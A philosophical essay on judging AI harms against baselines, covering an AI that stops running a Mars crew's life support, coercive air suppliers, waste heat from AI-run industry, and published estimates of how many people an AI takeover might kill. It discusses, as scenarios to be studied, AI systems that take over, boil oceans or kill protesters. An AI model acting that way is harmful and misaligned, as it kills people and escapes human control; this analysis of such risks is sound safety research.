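Richards and colleagues expect AI systems to help detect, diagnose and fix faults in spacecraft air and water systems. A future system might go further and build the whole plant for a crew stranded on Mars whose own equipment is failing. It could make oxygen from local ice and power the plant with solar panels that it also built. If the AI stopped running the plant after a year, the crew would die.

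If the AI is the provider, McMahan's criteria make this a case like Dutch Boy. The system let the crew die rather than killing them, because it supplied the protection, the protection needed its continuing work, and the crew already needed air before the system arrived. However, the boy was hungry and had tried to get somebody else to come, and the AI might not have such excuses. A system that stopped without warning, or without giving the crew instructions for running the plant, would be much more like a boy who never called for help.

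Part of the case for letting people stop helping is that helping burdens them, as the boy's hunger shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Kamm's view that some reasons for the rule against doing harm concern the status of the victim and apply equally to machines. Reasons based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience. If so, a machine could have all of the boy's duties without his claim to a rest. A company that owned the machine could object to paying for its power and repairs, but a claim about money is usually weaker than a claim about one's own body.

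In practice the company would probably count as the provider, because an AI system cannot legally own solar panels at present. The system would be acting on the company's behalf, as a second firefighter might move a net for the first. If it stopped against the company's instructions, it would be more like an intruder in the plant, and "withdrawal of aid" would be a misleading description. The encyclopedia also cites Woollard's view that the distinction between doing and allowing, applied to people who design and use machines, depends partly on norms that are still unsettled.

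The verdict also depends on which part of the habitat the system removes. If it scraped the soil off the roof and left the crew exposed to radiation, it would be doing what the pipe sealer did, because the soil needed no further work. Emptying full oxygen tanks seems equally bad. Kamm's idea that a person has a stronger claim to what he has independently of someone's current efforts helps explain this. The soil and the stored oxygen would have protected the crew if the system had vanished, while the machines making new oxygen would eventually have stopped.

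In the earlier cases, the crew needed rescuing before the AI came. Suppose a company instead invites 2,000 people to leave Earth, where they had air, and live in a settlement where its AI makes the air. McMahan classes a case as letting die only if the agent did not cause the victim's need for aid, and here the company helped cause it. The settlers agreed to come, unlike people the company had kidnapped, but their children did not agree.

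A case from Nathan Hanna, described in the encyclopedia, suggests how strong the company's duty would be. Someone has poisoned a teapot that another person will drink from in the afternoon. If she has to choose between warning the victim and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn the victim, although she would normally have to save five people instead of one. She owes more to the person she endangered than to strangers. The comparison is imperfect because the company's settlement, unlike the poisoning, may have been a reasonable venture. It still seems wrong for the company to treat the settlers as strangers it happens to be helping.

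### An AI that took the air supply over

A different problem arises if people build the plant and run it for thirty years, and then an AI system takes over because it makes fewer mistakes. The last engineers retire, nobody trains new ones, and twenty years later the AI system stops.

McMahan's criteria conflict here. The system did not supply the plant, which suggests killing, but the plant needed the system's continuing effort, which suggests letting die. In Lange's version of the principles, withdrawing protection that someone else provided is killing. That seems to make this case killing, though the system arguably withdrew only its own labour and left the plant in place.

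McMahan also has a more general test, on which an agent kills someone who would have lived without further intervention by that agent. Lange sensibly adds that the death must result from what the agent did. If the system had vanished the day after the takeover, the engineers could have resumed control and everybody would have lived. Twenty years later, its disappearance would have killed them all. So on this test, the same stoppage becomes less like killing as people forget how to run the plant. This implies that their complaint against the system weakens as they come to depend on it more, which must be the wrong way round.

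This happens because the test compares the stoppage with the system's absence from that moment on. Had the system never taken over, there would still be engineers. Frances Howard-Snyder, in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, suggests another way to reach the comparison with never having taken over. She notes that how we count actions is somewhat arbitrary. Writing a life-saving cheque and then tearing it up can look like two acts, the second of which kills, or like a single complicated way of never giving money. She uses the idea to explain why some withdrawals seem like letting die, but it can also work in the other direction. Taking over the air supply and later stopping look like helping and then ceasing to help, but counted as one act they amount to taking away the settlers' ability to supply themselves.

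Howard-Snyder says that the time between two acts affects whether we count them as one, and twenty years is a long gap. The settlers might also share responsibility. If the company told them every year to keep training engineers and they voted to spend the money on swimming pools, they would have less of a complaint than if the company had locked them out of the control room. They would still have some complaint if the system stopped without notice, because they would have no time to train engineers.

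Richards and colleagues argue that people should always keep at least a medium level of control over applications that could kill, including AI that runs life-sustaining infrastructure. This would also help to preserve the skills that the settlers in the example lost, which matter because an overseer who has never run the system is a weak safeguard. But they warn that human oversight may be inadequate for increasingly complex systems, and that people who rely too heavily on automation may respond late or badly when something breaks.

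### Nozick's proviso and the bare-nature baseline

The air supplier could also defend itself by appealing to the bare-nature baseline. It could argue that without its plant there would be nothing to breathe, so anyone it keeps alive is better off whatever it charges.

Robert Nozick considered a closely related comparison in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of private property and a minimal state. John Locke had argued that people could come to own unclaimed things by working on them, at least where "enough, and as good" was left for others. Under Nozick's version of this proviso, claiming something must not make other people worse off than if it had stayed unowned and they could still use it. Nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for water. Nor may someone who owns one waterhole among many charge whatever he likes if all the others dry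 up.

But Nozick adds that the case would be different if the man's waterhole had survived because of special precautions he took. His other example is a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals. The researcher may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, even if he owns the entire supply and people will die without it. Others can still get the chemicals, so his owning the drug has not deprived them of anything they would otherwise have had.

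On Mars, almost any producer of air would resemble the researcher more than the owner of the waterhole, because the planet has no breathable air for anyone to take. A company that made oxygen from ice could say that the settlers lost nothing because it owned the oxygen, provided plenty of ice was left. If the company had claimed all the ice within reach, the proviso would apply, because settlers with their own equipment could otherwise have used that ice. So Nozick's baseline is slightly higher than bare nature. In it, the supplier doesn't own the resource, but people still have their tools and skills.

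The baseline is still very low, as Nozick acknowledged. He thought it was so far below what a society with private property could produce that people would rarely violate the proviso except in catastrophes. He saw this as a reason to think the free market would generally satisfy the proviso. A critic could equally see it as a reason to doubt that the proviso protects anyone very much.

G. A. Cohen made this objection in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). He imagined two people, A and B, who both live off land that neither owns. To use invented numbers, each gets 10 units of food. A then claims all the land and organises the work more efficiently. He keeps 30 units of the food and gives B 11 units of it in return for his work. B is better off than he was when nobody owned the land, so A has satisfied the proviso. But if B had claimed the land first, he might have had the 30. If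 they had owned it jointly, B could have refused any plan that gave him much less than A. Cohen saw no good reason to compare B's position only with the one in which the land stayed unowned. He also complained that the proviso does not count B's loss of independence, since he now takes orders from A.

A defender of Nozick could reply that A's plan created the extra food, and that B has no claim to the results of A's talent. This reply has some force if B could never have organised the work himself, but much less if A merely got there first. The defender could also say that joint ownership would heavily restrict A by giving B a veto over everything A does. Cohen accepted that people who jointly own the world might have very little real control over their own lives, so joint ownership is not obviously the right baseline either. His objection shows that it is too weak a test of fairness to ask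 only whether people are better off than they would be if nobody owned anything, but it does not establish what a fair share would be.

The objection is even stronger against the pure bare-nature baseline. Without any human-made conditions, the resident of the sealed housing would have a welfare of 5. By this baseline, a supplier that left her at 6 would have benefited her, even if she had helped pay for the machines and the supplier could have provided a life at 60 at almost no cost. Nobody with a choice would agree to this standard before learning whether they would be the supplier or the resident.

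### "We will stop supplying air"

A supplier of air can gain power over the people who breathe it just by saying that it might cut them off. In "Coercion" (1969), Nozick argued that a threat makes the consequences of refusing a proposal worse than they would have been in the normal or expected course of events, whereas an offer makes the consequences of accepting better. The word "expected" covers both what people predict and what morality requires, and these may differ.

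Nozick illustrates this with a drug addict whose usual dealer, who normally sells him drugs for a set price, says he can have them only if he beats somebody up. This is a threat, because the addict would normally have got the drugs for money. If the usual dealer has been arrested and a stranger makes the same proposal, it is an offer, because the addict did not expect anything from the stranger. Nozick also describes a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what morality requires. When these two baselines differ, Nozick tentatively suggests using the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers, so both the usual dealer and the slave owner are making threats.

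The example of the dealer shows why dependence matters. Suppose a company has supplied a settlement with air for ten years and now says it will stop unless the settlers give up their elected council. The settlers expected the supply to continue, so this is a threat, even if the company had no duty to begin supplying them. If a company that had never supplied them made the same proposal in an emergency, it could accurately call it an offer of rescue only if it had no duty to rescue them. If it had such a duty, morality would have required it to supply the air anyway, which the settlers would clearly prefer.

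The supplier can easily manipulate the predicted course of events. It could write into the first contract that the air stops for anyone who votes for the council, then say ten years later that it was only reminding people of the terms. Or it could cut off the air for an hour each week until interruptions seemed normal, then offer to end them in exchange for obedience. The slave owner's proposal works the same way. A reasonable test for air therefore has to depend mostly on what the supplier owes people, as the entitlement baseline does.

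Not every announcement about stopping is a threat. A supplier whose machinery is wearing out might warn that the air will fail in March unless the settlers help with repairs. This is a warning because the supplier is not choosing the outcome in order to change their behaviour. A demand for money can be fair if it covers the cost of running the plant and the settlers can afford it. "We will stop supplying air", with no condition attached, is strictly a statement of intent, not a threat or an offer. But the settlers would naturally ask what they could do to change the supplier's mind, and a clever supplier would expect them to.

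### Cockell on liberty and manufactured air

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has discussed manufactured air as a problem of government, notably in *Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2013) and *Interplanetary Liberty* (2022). On Earth, even a brutal government can't easily ration the air, and a person who falls out with the authorities may be able to escape to the hills or to another country. In a settlement on the Moon or Mars, the outside is immediately lethal and someone has to produce all the oxygen. Cockell thinks this would give great power to whoever controlled production.

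This can limit people's freedom even if their rulers are not wicked. One careless or angry person could puncture a wall and kill everyone behind it, so the settlers would have good reason to want inspections, restrictions on movement and close supervision of one another. Each rule might be sensible, but together they could create a way of life that few people on Earth would accept. Rebellion would also be unusually dangerous, because a fight in the oxygen plant could kill both sides.

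Cockell's main remedy is to spread oxygen production across several independent organisations, with enough spare capacity that none of them can hold the population to ransom. This would reduce the moral difficulty as well as the political one. If one of ten suppliers stopped and the other nine could make up the difference, the settlers would lose some money or comfort, and there would be no need to ask whether the supplier had killed anybody. However, the remedy is expensive, and a small settlement may struggle to afford even one reliable plant. Suppliers could also collude to raise prices or punish troublemakers.

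If AI systems ran the plants, suppliers with different owners might not be independent. If ten separately managed companies used copies of the same system, an instruction or software error that stopped one plant might stop them all on the same day. To get the protection Cockell wants, the settlement would need different systems in different plants, or at least some equipment that people could run by hand.

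Cockell's comparison with Earth also gives a better reason to care about where air comes from than the bare-nature baseline does. The advantage of natural air is that people can breathe it without anyone's permission, not that it is natural. If a machine replaced it with air of exactly the same quality, everyone breathing it would have to stay on good terms with whoever ran the machine.

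## Keeping people alive while AI industry destroys the environment

AI-run industry could leave everybody dependent on manufactured air, even if nobody planned it. Factories, power stations and data centres give off heat and waste, and machines can tolerate far more of both than people. If AI systems that did not need a habitable environment outdoors kept expanding this industry, people might eventually survive only in places that somebody cooled, sealed and supplied.

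### Heat from a growing industry

How soon this could happen depends mainly on how fast the industry grows. *The industrial explosion*, an essay about the physical economy once AI can do all cognitive work, argues that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what industries buy from each other to reach a similar estimate, that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. Both estimates describe an economy that nobody has seen, and a shortage of one mineral could slow its growth, but they make it reasonable to ask what a dozen doublings would do to the planet.

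Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and absorbs about 70% of it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. To keep a steady temperature, it has to radiate heat into space as fast as it takes heat in. The heat it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, so a small percentage increase in heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of that percentage. The surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. If industry added heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight, the surface would warm by about 288 × 0.01 ÷ 4, or 0.7 K.

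That 1% is about 60 times the energy people use today. The table uses the same rule to show how long today's energy use would take to grow to larger amounts.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Direct warming | Years at 1% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.7 K | 410 | 6 |
| 10% | 600 | 7 K | 640 | 9 |
| 100% | 6,000 | 54 K | 870 | 13 |

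These figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. With the usual estimates of these feedbacks included, 1% more heat would cause closer to 2 K of warming. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used simple models of Earth-like planets and found that if energy use kept growing by about 1% a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from the planet or from its star.

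Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception at first, because they mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. But they take up land, and an industry that kept growing would eventually need more sunlight than the ground receives. Industry could also poison the air or water long before it overheated them. So the heat calculation gives a rough upper limit on how long industry could grow on Earth before people needed shelter from it.

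### Prepotent AI and human fragility

People could stop such an industry if they noticed the danger and still controlled the machines. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) are concerned with AI that people could not stop. They call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then halt or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed to try. People might still be able to steer a prepotent system, for example by persuading it to build in deserts instead of on farmland.

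Critch and Krueger do not assume that such a system would be more intelligent than people in every way. It might be better only at science and engineering, or at persuading nations to hand over their resources. Or it might copy itself too fast for anyone to respond, as a virus can kill an animal far more complex than itself.

Critch and Krueger then argue that people can live only in a narrow range of conditions. We need oxygen, liquid water and complex food, and temperature, air pressure and radiation must stay within limits. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people would need machines to keep them alive. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore kill us, and they conclude that a prepotent system would probably bring about one of these states unless people tried to prevent it. They compare this to picking a planet at random and hoping we can live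 on it.

The comparison with a random planet is the weakest part of the argument, because an AI industry would start from the present Earth and its builders would want to survive. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much care people take, and they leave open how much would be enough. But the argument still holds without random changes if the industry keeps growing with no built-in limit, since steady growth in heat or pollution will eventually take the Earth out of the survivable range.

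Critch and Krueger's definition of misalignment uses a threshold baseline, set at the survival of the species. A prepotent system counts as misaligned if it brings about conditions in which humanity cannot survive. Suppose a system boiled the oceans but kept a million people alive in shelters indefinitely. It would not count as misaligned if "conditions" includes the shelters, because the species survives, but it would if the word refers to the Earth without life-support machinery. Critch and Krueger were writing about extinction, and they say that a different threshold might suit other purposes.

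In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch named the side effects of many competing AI systems as the most likely source of existential risk. He and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman later included a scenario of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which nobody intends the "omnicide", their term for the killing of all or almost all humans. In the scenario, robots become common, win legal rights, and by the early 2030s do nearly all the work and most of the buying. Landowners then cover their fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, because these have become more profitable than crops. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases in some regions. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes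 to matter, and machines kill the violent protesters as pests. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

The scenario is an illustration, and its dates are very early. It also depends on governments granting robots property and votes without reserving any farmland for people, which seems avoidable. On the no-action baseline, each landowner could make the same excuse as the arms trader, since the same people would have starved even if he had kept growing wheat.

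### How many people might survive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify a different case, in which AI systems take over. By this he means that they gain effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so his figures are best read as precise statements of his opinion.

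Greenblatt lists three ways AI systems could kill people. They might kill people in order to win or keep power. Their industry might kill people as a by-product, by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. The systems might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. He thinks industry is the most likely cause of extinction, at about 15%, while a desire to kill adds perhaps 4%. He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25% given a takeover. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

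The estimate is no higher because Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would take very little from an industry expanding into space. The universe is expanding, so a later start puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, but a short delay loses very few. He guesses that keeping people alive would delay the industry's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually reach. A system with even a slight concern for people might accept that. It might also expect something in return from someone else who cared about humans, such as aliens it met later. He thinks there is about an 85% chance of some motive of this kind and about an 80% chance that it would be enough, so the chance of both is roughly 70%.

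An AI system might shelter people rather than spare the Earth because sheltering them would delay its industrial expansion less. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that a system might expand at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moves everyone inside, and then finish expanding. He thinks sparing the Earth and growing mostly in space would take longer, probably less than a year but possibly up to three. If building shelters delayed expansion by one month and sparing the Earth delayed it by twelve, a system willing to wait two months for our sake would build the shelters and boil the oceans.

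He gives several reasons why slight concern might not save anyone. A system might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long. Several systems might be racing one another, so any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. Or a system might never get around to saving people, as people rarely get around to their smallest priorities.

One commenter made a more basic objection. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a system that cared slightly about Earth might still prefer to have one more galaxy, and a billionth of the reachable galaxies could easily be one galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, in which an agent will give up a small share of what it has even after learning that it is very rich. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian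 people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

Both seem right about the kind of agent they have in mind. A system that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would behave like the buyer of peaches, while most people would not. We don't know which one advanced AI would resemble. After further thought, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%.

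The argument about the resources needed to keep people alive is older than his notes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already explained in *But why would the AI kill us?* why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would destroy them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, and if it left the biosphere alone but enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of the people who built it, since they might build another superintelligence. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car and which now survive mostly because people like them.

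Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the post ignored the quantities involved. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable enough for people to survive would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting animals, honouring gods that most people don't believe in, and many other minor aims. Christiano still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. He was more worried about wars between AI systems, in which a delay of a few days could decide the outcome, and about weak systems that could not win without killing people.

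Soares answered that he had set out to discuss an indifferent AI, while this objection was about an AI that cared a little. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but doubted that we would like the result. People who preserved a wilderness might also alter it to stop the animals from suffering. Similarly, an AI might preserve an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares would not count as our survival.

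Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expected either relatively few deaths or nearly total extinction. He argued that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, which would give an AI a reason to exterminate them. He also pointed out that when an airliner crash kills anyone, it kills everyone aboard about half the time and rarely kills an intermediate share. He estimated a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

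Levin says this implies about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. The figure is right if the 63% covers the futures without a takeover and the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 89%. But this excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Christiano's estimate of what it would take to keep people alive makes more plausible. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, though it applies less to Greenblatt's shelters if the AI already holds effectively all power when the oceans begin to warm. An AI with slightly less power might well decide that shelters full of angry people were too dangerous.

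### What the shelters are better than

None of these writers thinks a takeover would be acceptable even if everyone lived. Greenblatt says it would leave people disempowered and probably make the future much worse, and Christiano says he cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. But they count life in shelters as survival, so people only have to be alive to count as survivors in their estimates.

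Much depends on where Greenblatt's definition of death puts that threshold. Under this definition, an AI that rewired a man's brain to make him approve of it would have killed him if he had not given informed consent and would have considered the change as bad as death. He would not count as dead if the AI instead moved him underground and boiled every lake he had ever swum in. The definition is suitable for counting deaths but would be a poor measure of harm, because it counts drastic changes made without consent to people's minds but not to the world around them.

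Someone could still call the shelters good by comparing them with what would happen if the AI expanded without building any. This is a no-action baseline, but the only action it removes is building the shelters, and the industry expands either way. If we count everything the AI does as the action, then without that action people could still live outdoors, and the shelters only reduce a harm that the AI causes. The verdict depends on how many of the AI's actions we count, as it did for the AI that took over an air supply and later stopped.

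Soares uses a much higher baseline, the best future that humanity could have built among the stars. By that standard, survival in shelters on a dead Earth and extinction are both nearly total losses, so he has spent little time on which is more likely. Another participant in the discussion objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets the galaxies. Soares thinks they would change their minds on reflection. Perhaps some would, but a warning that "everyone will die" will also reach people who haven't changed their minds, and they would reasonably feel misled if the speaker meant that humanity would lose the galaxies.

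If Greenblatt is right that even sparing the whole Earth would take only about a billionth of the available resources, then an AI that boils the oceans has almost no excuse. As in the sealed-housing example, a much better policy was available. The fewer resources it takes to keep people alive, the more likely they are to survive, but the harder it is to defend giving them nothing more.

Shelters for people would also not protect other species. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* noted that an AI which cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as humans would need to use far more resources, because it would have to maintain the ecosystems those animals depend on. If an AI did maintain those ecosystems, people would also be able to live outdoors again.

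### A guaranteed minimum

Some researchers would prefer to specify in advance what an AI must protect. David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, proposed a "night watchman" in a series of tweets in 2022. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects the tweets and his later statements. ("MVP" means "minimum viable product", the simplest version of something that works.) The night watchman would be an AI more powerful than any rival, but its only job would be to guarantee its citizens a basic level of security. Everyone else could then have their own AI, because the night watchman would stop these systems from going to war.

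Dalrymple gives the night watchman a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. Each citizen scores zero if nobody has violated their boundaries and they have baseline access to natural resources. Violations and shortfalls push the score below zero, and the system's utility is the score of whoever is worst off. If one person would score −10 under one plan and a billion people would each score −9 under another, the system would choose the second plan. It would get no credit for making anyone rich, since nobody can score above zero.

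A boundary here is whatever separates a person from the world outside, such as the skin. Dalrymple hopes to define it mathematically with Markov blankets, which are sets of variables through which everything outside a thing must act to affect what is inside. Protecting boundaries would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A simple version would also stop a surgeon from removing the tumour, because a scalpel crosses the skin. Dalrymple accepts that the system would need some way to recognise consent.

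Air and heat are harder to handle because they constantly cross everyone's boundaries. If every crossing were a violation, a neighbour's breath would be one. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an online exchange, Dalrymple agrees that protecting boundaries is not enough for safety and that developers would probably have to specify clean air and clean water separately. A commenter asks how much of a toxin someone can give you before it violates your boundary. The idea of a boundary doesn't include a threshold, so the designers would have to choose one.

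They could base the number on conditions before industry, present conditions, or the limits of what people can survive. The table gives approximate figures for each.

| Condition | Pre-industrial | Present | Survivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 280 | 425 | Several thousand, as in a submarine |
| Average surface temperature of the Earth | 14 °C | 15 °C | Almost any, if people stay in cooled shelters |
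| Yearly radiation dose per person (millisieverts) | 2.4, from natural sources | 3, including medical scans | Over 100, as on a space station |

The pre-industrial standard is an earlier-state baseline with an early date. It is an odd standard for people who have never lived in pre-industrial conditions, although it sounds the most demanding. Meeting it would require removing a great deal of carbon dioxide, and applying it to radiation would count a useful medical scan as falling short of the standard. It also wouldn't guarantee cleaner lungs, since many people before industry breathed smoke from indoor fires in the evenings.

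Present conditions are easier to measure and suit the crops, cities and bodies that exist now. But the designers would have to choose a fixed date for the baseline. If each year's air were compared with the previous year's, an industry could make the air 1% dirtier every year without exceeding the baseline by more than 1%, and after 70 years the air would be twice as dirty. The designers would also have to choose which place's air to use, because the air in Delhi is many times dirtier than the air in Reykjavik. A global average would allow the industry to pollute one city if it cleaned the air in another.

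The survivable standard is hardest to defend for a very powerful AI, which could easily provide better conditions. A government running an ordinary economy can at least argue that stricter pollution limits would make people poorer. But a limit that a healthy adult survives may still kill an infant or someone with asthma.

The designers also need to specify where to take the measurements for all three standards. Filtered air in a sealed building can be as clean as air before the industrial revolution, and thick walls can reduce radiation below the natural level. If the standard applies to the air each citizen breathes, the AI can ruin the outdoors and still earn a perfect score. The designers can prevent this by measuring outdoor air, or by counting the outdoors among the natural resources to which everyone has baseline access. The second option seems closer to Dalrymple's wording, but he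 would need to say how much outdoor space each person should have.

### Preserving Earth and optimising everything else

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), Seth Baum and Andrea Owe of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute suggest protecting the whole planet. They would preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearrange the rest of the reachable universe to produce as much moral value as possible. Depending on what counts as moral value, this might mean turning distant planets into vast minds that experience well-being, or filling them with ecosystems.

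Baum and Owe's proposal answers a problem they call the Difficult Question. Suppose that people could replace humanity with something better in every morally relevant respect, but everyone alive would die. Someone who wants to maximise value has a reason to make the replacement, while most people would be horrified. Baum and Owe think both sides could have nearly everything they want. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and there are at least 100 billion galaxies, so the maximisers would lose almost nothing by leaving one solar system alone. Nick Bostrom had already made a similar suggestion, but with our whole galaxy set aside.

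They add that the arrangement would hedge against mistakes. If people told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled the universe with smiley faces instead, people and animals would still be living on Earth. Baum and Owe acknowledge that this works only if the boundary holds. The arrangement might also help rival groups agree, since people who feared replacement would have less reason to fight those who wanted to build the technology.

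A strict maximiser can reply that if something better could exist on Earth, we should put it there too. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this view and can't rule it out. Others would leave the whole universe as it is, because they value natural processes even on lifeless planets. Baum and Owe are more sceptical of this view, because turning dead worlds into something like Earth seems clearly good to them. They describe their overall case as strong but not definitive.

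Another objection is that Earth's inhabitants and the new beings might benefit from living together. The new beings could help us with our problems, and might enjoy having us as pets or historical curiosities. Baum and Owe answer that if the new beings enjoyed us as pets, they might enjoy the Earth even more as a wildlife reserve. Baum and Owe also doubt there is much value in preserving Earth's life without preserving the Earth, so they disagree with anyone who would be content with shelters.

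Baum and Owe's proposal is advice for people who can still choose, and would not restrain an AI that had already taken over. They say that preservation means keeping conditions within some range but don't specify the range, so somebody would still have to decide how warm the Earth should be and how clean its air. They also don't say where the boundary would be. It would have to protect the Earth's sunlight, or the builders outside could freeze the planet without touching it. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them. If the builders surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap that followed the Earth around its orbit, they would give up about one part in two billion of the Sun's power. They would also have to keep the heat from their collectors away from the Earth.

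## Status quo bias, the reversal test and the case for preserving what exists

Baum and Owe want to preserve the Earth we have, and most people would probably agree before hearing an argument. That agreement might come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it already exists. If people defend today's air, forests and lifespans only because they are used to them, there is no special reason to use present conditions as the baseline for judging AI's effects on the world. But people also have good reasons for keeping some of what they have, and a critic needs a way to tell those reasons from habit.

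### Experiments on keeping the existing option

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser were the first to demonstrate the bias in experiments. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), they gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked students whether to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance was uninvested money. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of it into one of the four options, and moving it would cost almost nothing. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the great-uncle had already bought them and 21% when he had bought something else.

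Most of the other questions showed the same pattern, though often less clearly. The difference between an option's popularity as the status quo and its popularity as an alternative was significant at the 10% level in 31 of 54 comparisons. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations, where N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version:

- Share choosing the option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N
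- Share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83N

If two options would each attract half of people on equal terms, making one of them the status quo raises its share to about 59%. With four equally popular options, the status quo gets about 38% and the others about 21% each. In general, being the status quo raises an option's share by 0.17 × (1 − N), where N is the share it would attract on equal terms. The increase is therefore largest for options that few people would otherwise choose, and it disappears for an option that everyone would choose anyway.

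In another question, closer to a decision about the environment, students played a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They all received the same information about needs, but in different versions they were told that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought. On average they gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. Raising the precedent by 200,000 acre-feet therefore raised the average allocation by 47,000, almost a quarter as much. Some of this effect could be reasonable, since the previous commissioner might have known something that the students didn't.

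The results were more mixed when students' own first decisions became the status quo for a second decision. Students leased aircraft for an airline, then leased again after the economic forecast changed. Two of the four versions showed a significant pull toward the first choice. The other two showed no significant difference, and in one of them the difference was in the opposite direction, away from the first choice.

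Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. In 1986, only 9.8% of Harvard employees enrolling in a health plan for the first time chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 31% of all other employees. Newcomers were younger on average, but the gap remained within each age group. Among people aged 52 to 61, half of those enrolled since before 1980 had the old plan, compared with about a quarter of recent arrivals. This is good evidence that people tend to keep the plan they have, but weaker evidence that they are irrational to do so, because changing plans could mean losing a doctor who had known them for years.

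In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use several such studies in their case against the bias. One surveyed Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% preferred the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is easy to think of other explanations for any one study, such as that a household that often loses power might already own a generator. But they point out that further experiments have ruled out many of these explanations, and they think the evidence as a whole suggests a widespread bias.

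At least one preregistered replication has supported the basic effect. *Revisiting status quo bias*, by Xiao, Lam and colleagues, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions with 311 American participants in one experiment and 316 in another, and found strong support for the bias in three of the four. The decisions were hypothetical and concerned matters such as budgets, so the results show that the bias exists but not how strongly it would affect a decision about the future of the Earth.

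### Losses, inaction and age

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, may explain part of the bias. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to randomly chosen people. The owners wanted around $7 to sell their mugs, while people without one would pay only around $3. In a similar study that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment should have given about half of them the item they liked less.

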